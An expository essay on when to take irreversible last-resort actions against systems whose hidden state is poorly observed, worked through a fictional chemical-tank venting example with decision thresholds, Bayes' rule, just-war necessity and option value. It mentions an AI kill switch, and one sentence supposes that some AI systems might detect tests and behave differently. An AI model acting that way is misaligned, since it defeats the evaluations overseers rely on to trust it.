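# Irreversible last-resort interventions on systems whose internal state is poorly observed

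## What makes an intervention irreversible, and what makes it a last resort

An irreversible last-resort intervention is a drastic step that people take to stop a disaster. They cannot undo it, and they take it only when milder measures have failed or would come too late. For example, a fire crew may release toxic gas from a chemical tank to keep it from bursting, engineers may vent radioactive steam from a damaged reactor, or the operators of an advanced AI system may use a kill switch, which is any prepared way to stop the system quickly. The people who decide often cannot see inside the system, so they may do great harm to prevent a disaster that would not have happened.

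An example is a sealed tank at a chemical plant that nobody can open to inspect. Its contents may be stable, or a reaction inside may be building up pressure that will burst the steel. The crew can leave the tank alone, or open a valve and release the contents over the surrounding land. Leaving a dangerous tank alone causes 1,000 units of harm, a measure that combines deaths, injuries and damage. Venting causes 100 units whether or not the tank was dangerous. When the tank is dangerous, venting averts the disaster 95% of the time. Of all tanks of this kind, 2% are dangerous before any alarm has sounded. These numbers are fictional, and real crews seldom have such exact ones.

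| | Tank is dangerous | Tank is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 1,000 | 0 |
| Vent it | 150 on average | 100 |

The 150 is the 100 units that venting always costs, plus a 5% chance of suffering the 1,000 anyway.

The crew's decision depends on four quantities. Their *belief* is the probability they give to the dangerous state after the evidence so far, initially 2%. The *harm of doing nothing* is the harm that follows if the tank is dangerous and nobody acts, here 1,000 units. *Collateral harm* is the harm the intervention does whether or not it was needed, here 100 units. *Effectiveness* is the probability that the intervention averts the disaster when the system is dangerous, here 0.95. At a belief of 2%, the expected harm is 20 units if the crew leave the tank alone (2% of 1,000) and 101 if they vent it (100 plus 5% of 20), so without further evidence they should keep the valve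 shut. Venting has the lower expected harm once evidence of danger raises their belief above a level called the *intervention threshold*.

### Inferring the hidden state

The *hidden state* of a system is the condition inside it that determines whether it is dangerous and that observers can only infer from signals. For the tank, the signals might be the temperature of the outer wall, a pressure gauge and the smell near a seal. Each also has causes other than the state of the contents. A *false alarm* is a signal of danger from a safe system, as when afternoon sun warms the wall of a safe tank. A *miss* is the absence of a signal from a dangerous system, as when thick insulation keeps the wall of a dangerous tank cool. A hot wall is evidence of danger only to the extent that dangerous tanks have hot walls more often than safe tanks do, and a crew that has never met a dangerous tank of this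 make can only guess how often dangerous ones have hot walls. Repeating a reading may not help, because a jammed gauge shows the same figure each time.

Intervening can also destroy the evidence of whether it was necessary. Once the crew has vented the tank, the pressure is gone, and they may never find out whether the tank would have burst. A release that prevented a burst then looks the same as a needless one, which makes it hard to learn from past cases what the 2% or the 95% should have been. When the parties do not know such probabilities, or cannot agree on them or on the model for estimating them, they face *deep uncertainty*, and calculating expected harm no longer settles whether to intervene.

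### Degrees of irreversibility

Every act is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way. In an example from Sunstein (2008), *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. The word is useful only if it has a narrower meaning. Sunstein suggests a continuum based more on what it would cost to reverse an effect than on whether people can reverse it. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, names three variables for placing a change on such a scale: how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what is lost.

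Venting the tank has effects all along this scale. The gas cloud disperses within a day, and the plant can buy more of the chemical. Cleaning the soil under the cloud may take years and a large budget. If the gas kills a neighbour, that death is permanent. For emergencies, a rough definition is enough. Something is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost so much or take so long that it would defeat the purpose.

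Whether an intervention is irreversible then depends largely on who would have to undo it. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) defines a change as irreversible only for a particular party, one that will not outlive the effects, lacks the means to undo them, and has reason to regard what the change destroys as irreplaceable. Its example is Tanzania, where the government gave foreign investors 99-year leases on land. The country can wait for the leases to end, but the smallholders who farmed the land cannot. Similarly, if a release from a chemical plant ruined a village's wells, the plant's owners could pipe in clean water, but the village could not do so on its own.

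Researchers also use the word for different things. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the idea and found that 74.7% did not define it. "Irreversible" could refer to a change, its effects or the state it led to. In an emergency, the most important distinction is between irreversible acts and irreversible effects, and Verbruggen treats the revocability of an action separately from the reversibility of a system. The crew can stop venting at any moment by closing the valve, but they cannot recover the gas already released. Similarly, an operator who cuts the power to an AI system can restore the system if someone still holds the model's *weights*, the stored numbers needed to run it. Restoring it would not reverse the death of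 a patient during the outage in a hospital that relied on the system.

Doing nothing can be just as irreversible, since a burst tank also kills people. Sunstein warns that every option may cause irreversible losses. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions to prevent lasting damage to the climate uses up capital that can't be recovered, and it may push countries towards nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own. Pols and Romijn give an extreme example in which the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers. A species is lost forever either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer one course to the other.

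The tank case differs somewhat because venting does certain, immediate harm, whereas the burst may never happen, and a crew that waits ten minutes can usually still vent. Waiting can therefore have an *option value*, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. The size of a permanent loss matters more than the fact that it is permanent. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein remarks, but calls for no special precautions. The figures of 100 and 1,000 should already include any permanent loss.

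### What "last" means

Philosophers have developed the idea of a last resort mainly in the ethics of war and self-defence, where people also do permanent harm on poor information. Aloyo's *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* describes a common reading, on which a state may go to war only after it has tried the peaceful options that have a reasonable chance of success, for a reasonable time, and they have failed. Michael Walzer, whose book *Just and Unjust Wars* shaped the modern debate, objected to taking this rule literally, because there is always one more thing to try, such as another meeting or diplomatic note, and so nobody ever reaches the last resort. The crew at the tank could always take another reading of the gauge or call the manufacturer again. Aloyo concludes that theorists should drop the condition altogether, since keeping to it can require people to cause or allow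 severe harm.

The philosopher Seth Lazar keeps the last-resort condition but does not require people to exhaust every alternative. In his entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that other options always have some chance of success. On his view, war is the last resort if no milder option would avoid enough harm to make up for its lower chance of working, even if such options remain untried. Uniacke similarly treats last resort as a condition of necessity with the same structure as necessity in self-defence, and Henry Shue's chapter *Last Resort and Proportionality* equates it with the least evil means of resistance.

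Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) gives the fullest argument for the comparative reading. Lazar compares the options in pairs, and counts a more harmful option as necessary only if the extra harm it can be expected to avert justifies the extra harm it risks. He rejects the simple account, on which a defensive harm is necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by inflicting less. That account works when all the options are equally likely to succeed. But suppose a defender can shoot his attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or disarm her and break a rib, with a 0.5 chance. On the simple account he should disarm her, even if the chance were only 0.1, because disarming *could* work. One repair is to let the defender take the option with the best chance of success, as long as the harm is proportionate to the threat. But then he could kill her even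 if disarming had a 0.85 chance, for the sake of an extra 0.05. Lazar finds that every fixed cut-off runs into counterexamples of this sort.

Suppose the crew at the tank can also spray the steel with cold water, which does 10 units of harm and, if the tank is dangerous, averts the disaster half the time. They have time for only one measure. If they think the tank is 40% likely to be dangerous, venting averts 380 units of expected harm and spraying averts 200. Venting averts 180 more units than spraying and does 90 more units of harm, so it is the last resort even though nobody has tried the water. If they think the tank is 15% likely to be dangerous, venting averts only 67.5 more units than spraying, which is less than the extra 90 units of harm it does, so the crew should spray.

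The further measures Walzer points to are still available, but most are so unlikely to work that they can be left out of the comparison. A *last resort* is a measure to use only when every less harmful measure has failed or can be expected to fail in the time left. The example shows that "expected to fail" is a matter of degree, because whether an even chance of success is good enough depends on what the decision-maker believes about the system's state.

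The comparison must also use the evidence that people have at the time. Lazar imagines a defender who shoots his attacker, with no reason to suspect that a hidden button under his desk would raise an impenetrable barrier. The killing was unnecessary given the facts but necessary given his evidence. Lazar thinks the second sense matters here, because in almost every real case some gentler method exists that nobody at the scene knows how to use. A defender who throws a grenade when a single shot would do also fails the test, even if by luck nobody dies. So a crew may be right to vent a tank after strong warnings even if the tank was safe, and wrong to vent one on a hunch even if it was about to burst.

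Estimates of success deserve particular suspicion. Lazar writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people almost always overestimate how likely military force is to work and overlook its unintended consequences, so he wants international law to keep its restrictions on striking early. If venting were actually 60% effective instead of 95%, then at a belief of 40% it would avert only 40 units more than the water, and it would no longer be the last resort.

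### Proportionality, and the people who bear the harm

An intervention may be better than every other harmful option and still do too much harm. *Proportionality* excludes such interventions by requiring that the harm averted, relative to doing no harm at all, be great enough to justify the harm done. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) includes the chance of success in this condition, because the destruction in a hopeless war is out of proportion to its expected benefits. At a belief of 15%, venting averts 142.5 units of expected harm and does 100, so it is proportionate, but it is unnecessary as long as the crew has water. Without water, the only alternative is to leave the tank alone, and necessity and proportionality become the same condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* make the same point about a state whose only alternative to fighting is submission.

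McMahan (2016) explains in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* that traditional just war theory applies both conditions twice, to the war as a whole and to each act within it. Similarly, a crew that is right to vent may still be wrong to do so without first warning the people who live downwind.

In the calculations so far, a unit of harm counts the same whoever suffers it. Lazar instead gives harm to an attacker less weight than harm to a defender, usually because of the attacker's part in the threat, while bystanders keep strong protection. In the tank case there is no attacker, and the gas falls on neighbours who did nothing to create the danger, so the crew cannot give harm to them the reduced weight that self-defence allows. On Lazar's account, harming the neighbours might still be right as a lesser evil if the harm is very slight and the harm averted very serious.

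This kind of weighting can reverse a decision. Suppose that venting harms only farmers whom the explosion would not have reached, that their losses count double, and that spraying harms only the plant. At a belief of 40%, venting now does 200 weighted units of harm, 190 more than spraying, but averts only 180 more, so the crew should spray. The factor of two does not come from any theory, and people who expect to bear the harm will tend to propose a larger factor than others will.

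Self-interest can bias the decision toward acting too early or too late. A manager has a reason to vent too early if an explosion would destroy his factory while the gas would drift over farmers. He has a reason to vent too late if his company would pay for the spoiled chemicals and the clean-up while the explosion would hit the town. Pols and Romijn distinguish the party that initiates a change from the party it affects because questions of justice or paternalism can arise between them.

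Poor observation worsens the conflict. Lazar argues that the necessity requirement becomes harder to meet as a defender grows less sure that he faces a real and unjustified threat, and that in the extreme case it forbids force altogether. The expected-harm calculation for the tank already includes part of this effect, since venting can be expected to avert less harm when the tank is less likely to be dangerous. The rest concerns whether the crew can justify their decision to the farmer whose land they have poisoned. He has borne the loss for nothing if the tank was safe, and venting may leave the crew unable to show him that it was dangerous, even if it was.

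## How strong the evidence must be before acting

The crew can calculate the intervention threshold from the figures for the tank. Write *p* for their belief, *L* for the harm of leaving a dangerous tank alone (1,000 units), *C* for the collateral harm of venting (100) and *e* for its effectiveness (0.95). Leaving the tank alone has an expected harm of *pL*, and venting has one of *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*. Venting has the lower expected harm when

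*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

For the tank, this threshold is 100/950, or about 10.5%. If the risk of disaster is higher than that, the crew should vent the tank even if it is probably safe, because the disaster would be ten times as bad as releasing the gas.

Physicians face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis, and they have worked out most of the theory. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the same formula as above, with the threshold for treatment equal to the harm of the treatment divided by the product of its efficacy and the harm of the disease. Thresholds vary greatly with the illness. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, since it kills quickly, but want to be almost certain before they start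 chemotherapy. In the tank example, if venting worked less than 10% of the time, the threshold would exceed 100% and no evidence could justify venting. If the tank stood beside a school and a burst would do 5,000 units of harm, the threshold would fall to 2.1%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also let the decision-maker multiply the harm of treatment by a weight. If harm to the farmers downwind counts double, the threshold for venting doubles to 21%.

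The crew also have to define "dangerous" consistently. Suppose half of all reactions die down on their own. The crew can count every reacting tank in *p* and set *L* at 500, or count only the tanks that would burst and keep *L* at 1,000. If they count only the tanks that would burst and also set *L* at 500, they halve the expected harm twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe this double counting in medicine, where physicians often define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot.

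### What one alarm does to the belief

Suppose the tank has an alarm that sounds in 80% of dangerous tanks and 10% of safe ones. Among 10,000 tanks, 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are safe. The alarm sounds in 160 of the dangerous tanks and 980 of the safe ones, so 160 of the 1,140 tanks with a sounding alarm are dangerous, or 14%. This is an application of *Bayes' rule*, which gives the belief after a signal:

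(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.14

One alarm therefore raises the crew's belief from 2% to 14%. This is above the 10.5% threshold, so they should vent if they can learn nothing more. If the alarm does not sound, their belief falls to about 0.5%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the alarm, the odds that the tank is dangerous are 1 to 49. An alarm is eight times as likely from a dangerous tank as from a safe one. This *likelihood ratio* of 8 measures the strength of the evidence, and multiplying the earlier odds by it gives 8 to 49. The threshold of 10.5% corresponds to odds of 2 to 17, so the crew need evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 5.8 before they vent.

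The rarer dangerous tanks are, the stronger the evidence must be before the crew acts. If only one tank in 1,000 were dangerous, they would need a likelihood ratio of about 118. One alarm would leave the probability that the tank is dangerous below 1%, and a second, independent alarm would raise it only to 6%, so the crew would need three independent alarms before acting.

### Needless interventions

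About 86% of the tanks that the crew vent on one alarm are safe, but venting is still better than waiting if no stronger evidence is coming. Leaving all 1,140 tanks alone would lead to 160 disasters, with a total harm of 160,000 units. Venting them all causes 114,000 units of collateral harm, and the eight disasters it fails to avert add another 8,000. Venting therefore reduces total harm by 38,000 units, even though the 980 needless ventings cause 98,000 units of harm.

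Venting a dangerous tank saves 850 units on average, and venting a safe one wastes 100, so the crew can accept up to 8.5 needless ventings for each needed one. If they vent after a single alarm, they make about six needless ventings for each needed one. A manager who judged each decision by its outcome would count most of them as mistakes, and a crew that expected this would learn to vent too late. The manager would do better to ask what the crew knew at the time and whether, as far as anyone can tell after venting, alarms over the years had been right about as often as the crew assumed.

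Physicians seem to find these low thresholds hard to accept. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), reports that calculations put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at around a 2–3% probability of disease, whereas most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. In one study from Rwanda, 28 health professionals gave an average threshold of 52.5%, although their own estimates of the separate harms implied 2.8%. Including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold only to 11.9%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians give more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to other deaths, and that treating at the calculated threshold would mean treating more patients needlessly than they could accept.

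Giving some extra weight to harm one inflicts is defensible. But a crew that will not vent until it is at least 50% sure of the danger counts harm from the gas 4.75 times as heavily as equal harm from an explosion, and probably few crews would defend that figure. Stating the weight openly is better than expressing it as a vague demand for more proof.

Clinicians rightly accept weaker evidence for treating a patient when withholding treatment is more dangerous. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians decided whether to treat hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their decisions implied that they would treat a stable hospital patient once the probability of tuberculosis reached about 80%. For an unstable patient, who could die if treatment was wrongly withheld, the threshold was 3.4%.

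### Testing first

The crew may have a third option, testing again before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a physician with the same three options, both expressed as a probability of disease. The physician should withhold treatment if the probability is below the *testing threshold* and treat if it is above the *test-treatment threshold*, in both cases without testing. Between the two thresholds, the physician should test and follow the result.

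Suppose the crew have a second instrument that is harmless to use and as reliable as the alarm. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the alarm's, so that among tanks in the same condition, a false reading on one doesn't make a false reading on the other more likely. A positive reading would raise a belief of 1.4% to 10.5%, so 1.4% is the testing threshold. A negative reading would lower a belief of 34.6% to 10.5%, so 34.6% is the test-treatment threshold. The test is useful only between these thresholds, because outside them the crew would do the same thing whatever it showed. After one alarm their belief is 14%, well inside the range.

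A second positive reading would raise their belief to 57%, and a negative one would lower it to 3.5%. For the 1,140 tanks that set off the first alarm, the two policies compare as follows.

| | Vent on the first alarm | Test again, vent only if positive |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks vented | 1,140 | 226 |
| Safe tanks vented | 980 | 98 |
| Disasters | 8 | 38 |
| Total harm | 122,000 | 61,000 |

The second test halves the total harm, reducing it by 53.5 units per tank. It prevents needless releases from 882 safe tanks but allows about 30 more disasters, mostly in dangerous tanks that the second instrument misses. People who care only about preventing disasters would therefore object to it, while those who want only to avoid needless releases would ask for a third test. A perfect inspection would reduce the harm by 86 units per tank, so no test at this stage can reduce it by more.

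A real test may do harm. De Rooij and colleagues note that an invasive or expensive test can be a mistake even when the belief lies between the two thresholds. If drilling a sampling hole did 10 units of harm, the range of beliefs that justifies drilling would shrink to 2.9–30.8%. At 63 units, no belief would justify it, and the crew would have to choose between venting the tank and leaving it alone.

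The two thresholds also assume a yes-or-no test with fixed error rates. Many instruments show a number, and the user can choose the cutoff. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best cutoff depends on the belief before the test, and that ignoring this leads to too little testing. A crew whose belief before the test is 40% could set the second instrument to give a positive reading at a lower pressure. It would miss fewer dangerous tanks, so a negative reading would be more reassuring and might be enough to keep the valve shut.

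### Repeated observation

Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds apply when only one test is left. If more tests remain, the crew should be more confident before venting. The table below shows how confident they should be to vent immediately, given the number of tests left and the harm each test does.

| | Harmless tests | 10 units per test | 50 units per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests left | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
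| One test left | 34.6% | 30.8% | 15.4% |
| Two tests left | 70.4% | 57.4% | 15.4% |

When tests are harmless, the crew should vent at once only if a run of negative readings would still leave their probability estimate above 10.5%. If enough harmless tests are available, that requires near certainty at the outset. If a test does 50 units of harm, there is little reason to postpone venting. These figures assume that the tank cannot burst during a test. The next section covers that risk.

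The table is calculated by *dynamic programming*, which solves the last decision first and works backwards. With no tests left, the crew compare only venting with leaving the tank alone. With one test left, they work out what they would do after each possible reading, average the resulting harms, weighted by how likely each reading is, and compare this average with the harm of venting immediately. They then use those answers to solve the problem with two tests left.

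This kind of problem, in which people act repeatedly on a system whose state they can only infer, is called a partially observed decision process. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) illustrates it with machine maintenance. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) covers further models for quality control, auditing and deciding when to stop.

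*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) describes the simplest maintenance problem, in which a machine is either good or worn and the owner sees only the quality of its products. In each period the owner keeps the machine or pays a fixed price to replace it. If he keeps it, he pays the running cost, which is higher for a worn machine. A good machine may then wear out, with a known probability. The machine makes another product, good or poor, and the owner uses Bayes' rule to update his belief about whether the machine is worn. He can decide from his current belief alone, because it contains everything in the product history that matters for the decision.

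The machine's owner can replace it again later, but the crew can vent only once. The crew's problem is closer to *quickest detection*, in which an observer watches a stream of readings for a change at an unknown moment and can raise the alarm once. Albert Shiryaev solved the standard version in the 1960s. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) defines the aim as minimising the average delay between the change and the alarm, while keeping the probability of raising the alarm too early below some limit.

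The observer first raises the belief to allow for a change since the last reading, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust it for the new reading. If *r* is the probability of a change in each period, the first step takes the belief from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Suppose the crew know that a tank is safe at noon and that a safe tank has a 1% chance of becoming dangerous in each hour. If the alarm sounds in the first hour, their belief that the tank is dangerous rises to 7.5%. If it sounds again in the second hour, the belief rises to 42%, and if it is silent in the third, the belief falls to 14%. These figures assume that each hour's reading errs independently of the others.

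Shiryaev proved that the best policy is to raise the alarm the first time the observer's estimated probability that a change has occurred reaches a fixed level. If that level is 95%, at most 5% of alarms come too early, because the probability that nothing has changed is 5% or less whenever the observer raises the alarm.

Greater certainty requires a longer delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulate a noisy signal whose average rises by one standard deviation, with a 1% chance of the change in each period. When 12% of alarms come before the change, the average delay is about 7 readings. Cutting that share to 0.56% doubles the delay to 14 readings, and cutting it to 0.056% brings it to almost 19. At low error rates, each tenfold cut in false alarms adds roughly the same number of readings to the delay, between four and five in this example. That number depends mainly on how informative each reading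 is. In another of their examples, the average rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye on a plot, and detection takes about 500 readings after the change.

### When a single threshold is enough

Shiryaev's result is exact when the chance of a change is the same in every period, each reading is independent of the others once the time of the change is fixed, and the observer knows how readings behave before and after it. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that when readings depend on one another, an optimal policy is hard to find. A threshold on the belief is still close to optimal in many such cases if the observer tolerates very few false alarms, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same result. The crew at the tank tolerate a great many false alarms, so a guarantee that assumes very few is of little use to them.

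More generally, Krishnamurthy proves that in any problem with two hidden states where acting ends the matter, the beliefs at which acting is best have no gap between them. Suppose venting is best at a belief of 40% that the tank will burst, and also at 80%. A crew at 60% might hope for a message that would move them to 40% or 80% with equal chances. They would vent after either message, so they lose nothing by venting now. Venting is also best when the tank is certain to burst, so the beliefs that favor venting run from some threshold up to 100%.

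When decisions continue after the action, a single threshold may not be enough. Krishnamurthy gives an example with only two hidden states in which the best action switches three times as the believed probability of one state rises from 0 to 100%. In the machine problem, several conditions together rule this out, including that a worn machine costs more to run and makes poor products more often than a good one.

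When a system has more than two possible hidden states, the total probability of danger may not be enough to decide whether to act. Suppose a tank can be dangerous because of a reaction, which venting relieves, or because of a cracked shell, which will fail whether or not the crew vent. A 15% chance of a reaction is enough to justify venting. But if the 15% consists of a 5% chance of a reaction and a 10% chance of a crack, venting averts only 47.5 units of expected harm and causes 100, so the crew should leave the valve shut. Their manager therefore needs to know the probability of each cause, which a report of "15% dangerous" would leave out.

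### Errors in the figures

Two alarms raise the crew's belief that a tank is dangerous to 57% only if the alarms are independent. Suppose the sun heats the steel enough to set off both alarms in 5% of safe tanks, and other causes, acting on each alarm separately, bring its total false-alarm rate to 10%. Both alarms then sound in 5.3% of safe tanks, compared with 1% if they were independent, and hearing both raises the crew's belief only to 20%. That is still enough to justify venting. But if one tank in 200 were dangerous, a crew that assumed independence would put their belief at 24% and vent, when the correct figure, 6%, would be too low to justify it. Sensors that share a power supply can also fail together, so five of them may provide little more evidence than one.

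Even with a single alarm, the estimated error rates can be wrong. If the crew puts the chance of danger at 2% before the alarm, one alarm justifies venting only if fewer than 13.9% of safe tanks set it off. The crew's estimate of 10% might come from a trial in which 5 of 50 safe tanks set off the alarm, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%. The rate for dangerous tanks is usually even harder to establish. Even well-studied tests have uncertain error rates. De Rooij and colleagues report that modern genetic tests detect tuberculosis in 73–91% of people who have it and clear 96–98% of people who do not. A positive result could therefore multiply the odds of tuberculosis by 18 to 45. A trial is also a poor guide if the system can tell a test from real use and behave differently, as some AI systems might.

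Effectiveness is often the estimate with the least evidence behind it. Djulbegovic and colleagues observe that nobody can know how well a treatment will work in an individual patient, so the decision must rest on data from groups. The first crew to vent a tank of this kind have no such data. After one alarm, venting is justified only if it works at least 71% of the time. If the crew think it equally likely that venting works 95% or 45% of the time, they can use the average of 70% for a single decision, and venting is not justified. Even that average is too high if venting works worst on the most violent reactions, which do the most harm. If the crew cannot assign probabilities to such possibilities, they need the methods for deep uncertainty described in a later section.

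Small errors can add up. Suppose the share of dangerous tanks is 1.8% rather than 2%, the false-alarm rate is 12% rather than 10%, and venting works 85% of the time rather than 95%. None of these changes alone would reverse the decision to vent on one alarm, but together they lower the crew's belief that the tank is dangerous to 10.9% and raise the threshold for venting to 11.8%, so the crew should not vent. Venting anyway would add only about 7 units of expected harm, because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold. An error adds much more expected harm when it puts the crew far on the wrong side of the threshold, as would happen if they counted five alarms with one shared fault as five independent warnings.

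## What waiting is worth and what it costs

The calculations so far assumed that no tank bursts while the crew test it. In an emergency, people often learn more just by waiting. For example, a real reaction keeps heating the steel after sunset, so waiting until then helps the crew tell whether the heat comes from a reaction or from the sun. But a dangerous tank may burst in the meantime, so the crew must weigh what they would learn against the possible losses.

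### The higher bar for an irreversible act

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about wild land. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a project passes if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, found that an irreversible project can pass this test too early if people will soon know more about it.

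*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's cost-benefit manual, explains the fault in the ordinary cost-benefit rule with the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the crops would be worth, but not whether the standing forest will turn out to have a high or low value. The ordinary rule compares clearing the forest now with preserving it for ever. It leaves out a third option, which is to keep the forest for now, find out its value, and clear it only if that value is low. This is at least as good as preserving the forest for ever, because the owner can still choose to do that. Clearing now therefore has to beat a more attractive alternative, and some projects that pass the ordinary test fail this one.

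The value of waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher derived their result for a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome. New information about a forest's value can save its owner from clearing it by mistake, but only if the forest is still standing. The prospect of better research on rainforests is therefore a reason to conserve more of them today, even though the research may show that they are worth less than people now believe.

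The argument for waiting requires uncertainty, an irreversible act and a chance to learn. The OECD chapter says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* allows for one other benefit of delay, that the act itself may do more good, or less harm, later.

### How long the crew can wait

After one alarm, the crew's belief that the tank is dangerous is 14%, and venting at once has an expected harm of 107 units. Suppose that by waiting they will find out for certain whether the tank is dangerous, and let *h* be the probability that a dangerous tank bursts before they do. If the tank is safe, they keep the valve shut and nobody suffers any harm. If it is dangerous and still intact, they vent it, at an average of 150 units. Waiting therefore has an expected harm of

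0.14 × (1,000*h* + 150(1 − *h*)) = 21 + 119*h*

Waiting saves 100 units in the 86% of cases where venting would be needless, an average of 86 units. It loses 850 units whenever a dangerous tank bursts during the wait, an average of 119*h*, where *h* is the chance that a dangerous tank bursts in that time. Waiting therefore has a lower expected loss than the 107 units from venting now as long as *h* is below about 0.72. Because the tank is probably safe, the crew should wait even if a dangerous tank would be somewhat more likely than not to burst first.

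The limit on *h* falls quickly as the evidence of danger grows. It equals the odds at the intervention threshold, 2 to 17, divided by the current odds that the tank is dangerous. A second independent alarm raises the probability of danger to 57%, which lowers the limit to 9%. If a dangerous tank has a 10% chance of bursting each minute, the crew can wait about 12 minutes for a definite answer after one alarm, but less than a minute after two.

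Waiting rarely gives a definite answer, and venting may work less well later, for instance if foam has begun to block the valve. The table shows, for a crew with a belief of 14%, the highest *h* at which waiting is still better than venting immediately.

| What the crew learn by waiting | Late venting works 95% of the time | Late venting works 70% of the time | Late venting works 50% of the time |
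|---|---|---|---|
| The true state | 72% | 61% | 41% |
| One more reading, as reliable as the alarm | 56% | 38% | 7% |
| A weak reading, positive for 60% of dangerous tanks and 30% of safe ones | 18% | Never wait | Never wait |

If late venting worked less than about 34% of the time, the crew should not wait, even if waiting would give them a definite answer and no tank could burst in the meantime. They would learn what was wrong too late to do much about it. Environmental policy has the same problem. *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Partial Information* (Garcia, 2024) cites work by Sims and Finnoff on ecosystems with tipping points, where delay is worth less because a policy that would have worked earlier stops working.

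The crew may also be able to make venting less harmful while they wait. Suppose they can cut the harm from venting from 100 units to 40 by moving the neighbours away. Then waiting is better than venting at once if *h* is below 47%, even if they learn nothing.

If a tank stays intact, that is also some evidence that it is safe. If half of all dangerous tanks burst within an hour, a crew that waits an hour and sees nothing happen should lower their estimate of the chance that the tank is dangerous from 14% to 7.5%. That is below the 10.5% threshold for venting, so they should now keep the valve shut. But they were still wrong to wait if they could learn nothing else, because waiting an hour and then leaving an intact tank alone leads to the same disasters as never venting. The expected harm is 140 units, compared with 107 for venting at once. Crews whose tanks survive will tend to remember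 waiting as a good decision.

The crew also have to estimate *h*, often from less evidence than they have for anything else. An expert who tells them they must vent within minutes or lose the chance, as officials in East Palestine, Ohio, were told in 2023, is making a claim about *h*. The crew should ask what evidence supports it, just as they would with an alarm.

### Two meanings of option value

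Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways that people often confuse, and Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) compares them. *Quasi-option value*, which comes from Arrow, Fisher, Henry and later Hanemann, is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to postpone the act. The *Dixit-Pindyck option value*, named after Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment, is what people gain when they can choose between acting now and acting later with better information, instead of having to choose between acting now and never acting.

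To use quasi-option value in a decision, people also need what Traeger calls the *simple option value*, the gain from being able to act later rather than never if they learn nothing in between. They should act now only if the net benefit of acting now rather than never exceeds the sum of the two values. The Dixit-Pindyck value already accounts for all three quantities, so people should wait if it is positive and can follow the ordinary rule if it is zero.

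Leaving the tank alone has an expected harm of 140 units and venting it now has an expected harm of 107, so the net benefit of venting now is 33 units. The other quantities depend on *h*. The table assumes that the crew learn the true state by waiting and that late venting works as well as early venting.

| Chance that a dangerous tank bursts first | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
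|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86 | 33 | 86 | Wait |
| 20% | 86 | 9 | 62 | Wait |
| 80% | 24 | 0 | 0 | Vent now |

In the last row, the information is worth 24 units to a crew who wait, but they would have to give up 33 units to get it. A manager who heard that waiting had "an option value of 24" might postpone venting when the crew should vent at once. Quasi-option value can never be negative, so anyone who treated a positive value as a reason to wait would almost always wait. The OECD chapter confusingly uses the name "quasi-option value" for the gain from waiting over the better of acting now and never acting, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value when waiting is best.

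The main drawback of delaying an investment is usually that the returns come later. One of Traeger's examples is a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its expected net benefit is 1. An investor who waits one period learns the payoff first and invests only if it is 4. Waiting raises the expected net benefit to 1.5 but delays it by one period. Investing at once is better if the investor values a gain next period at less than two-thirds of the same gain today. In the tank example, the chance of a burst counts against waiting in the same way, although it usually grows much faster than interest.

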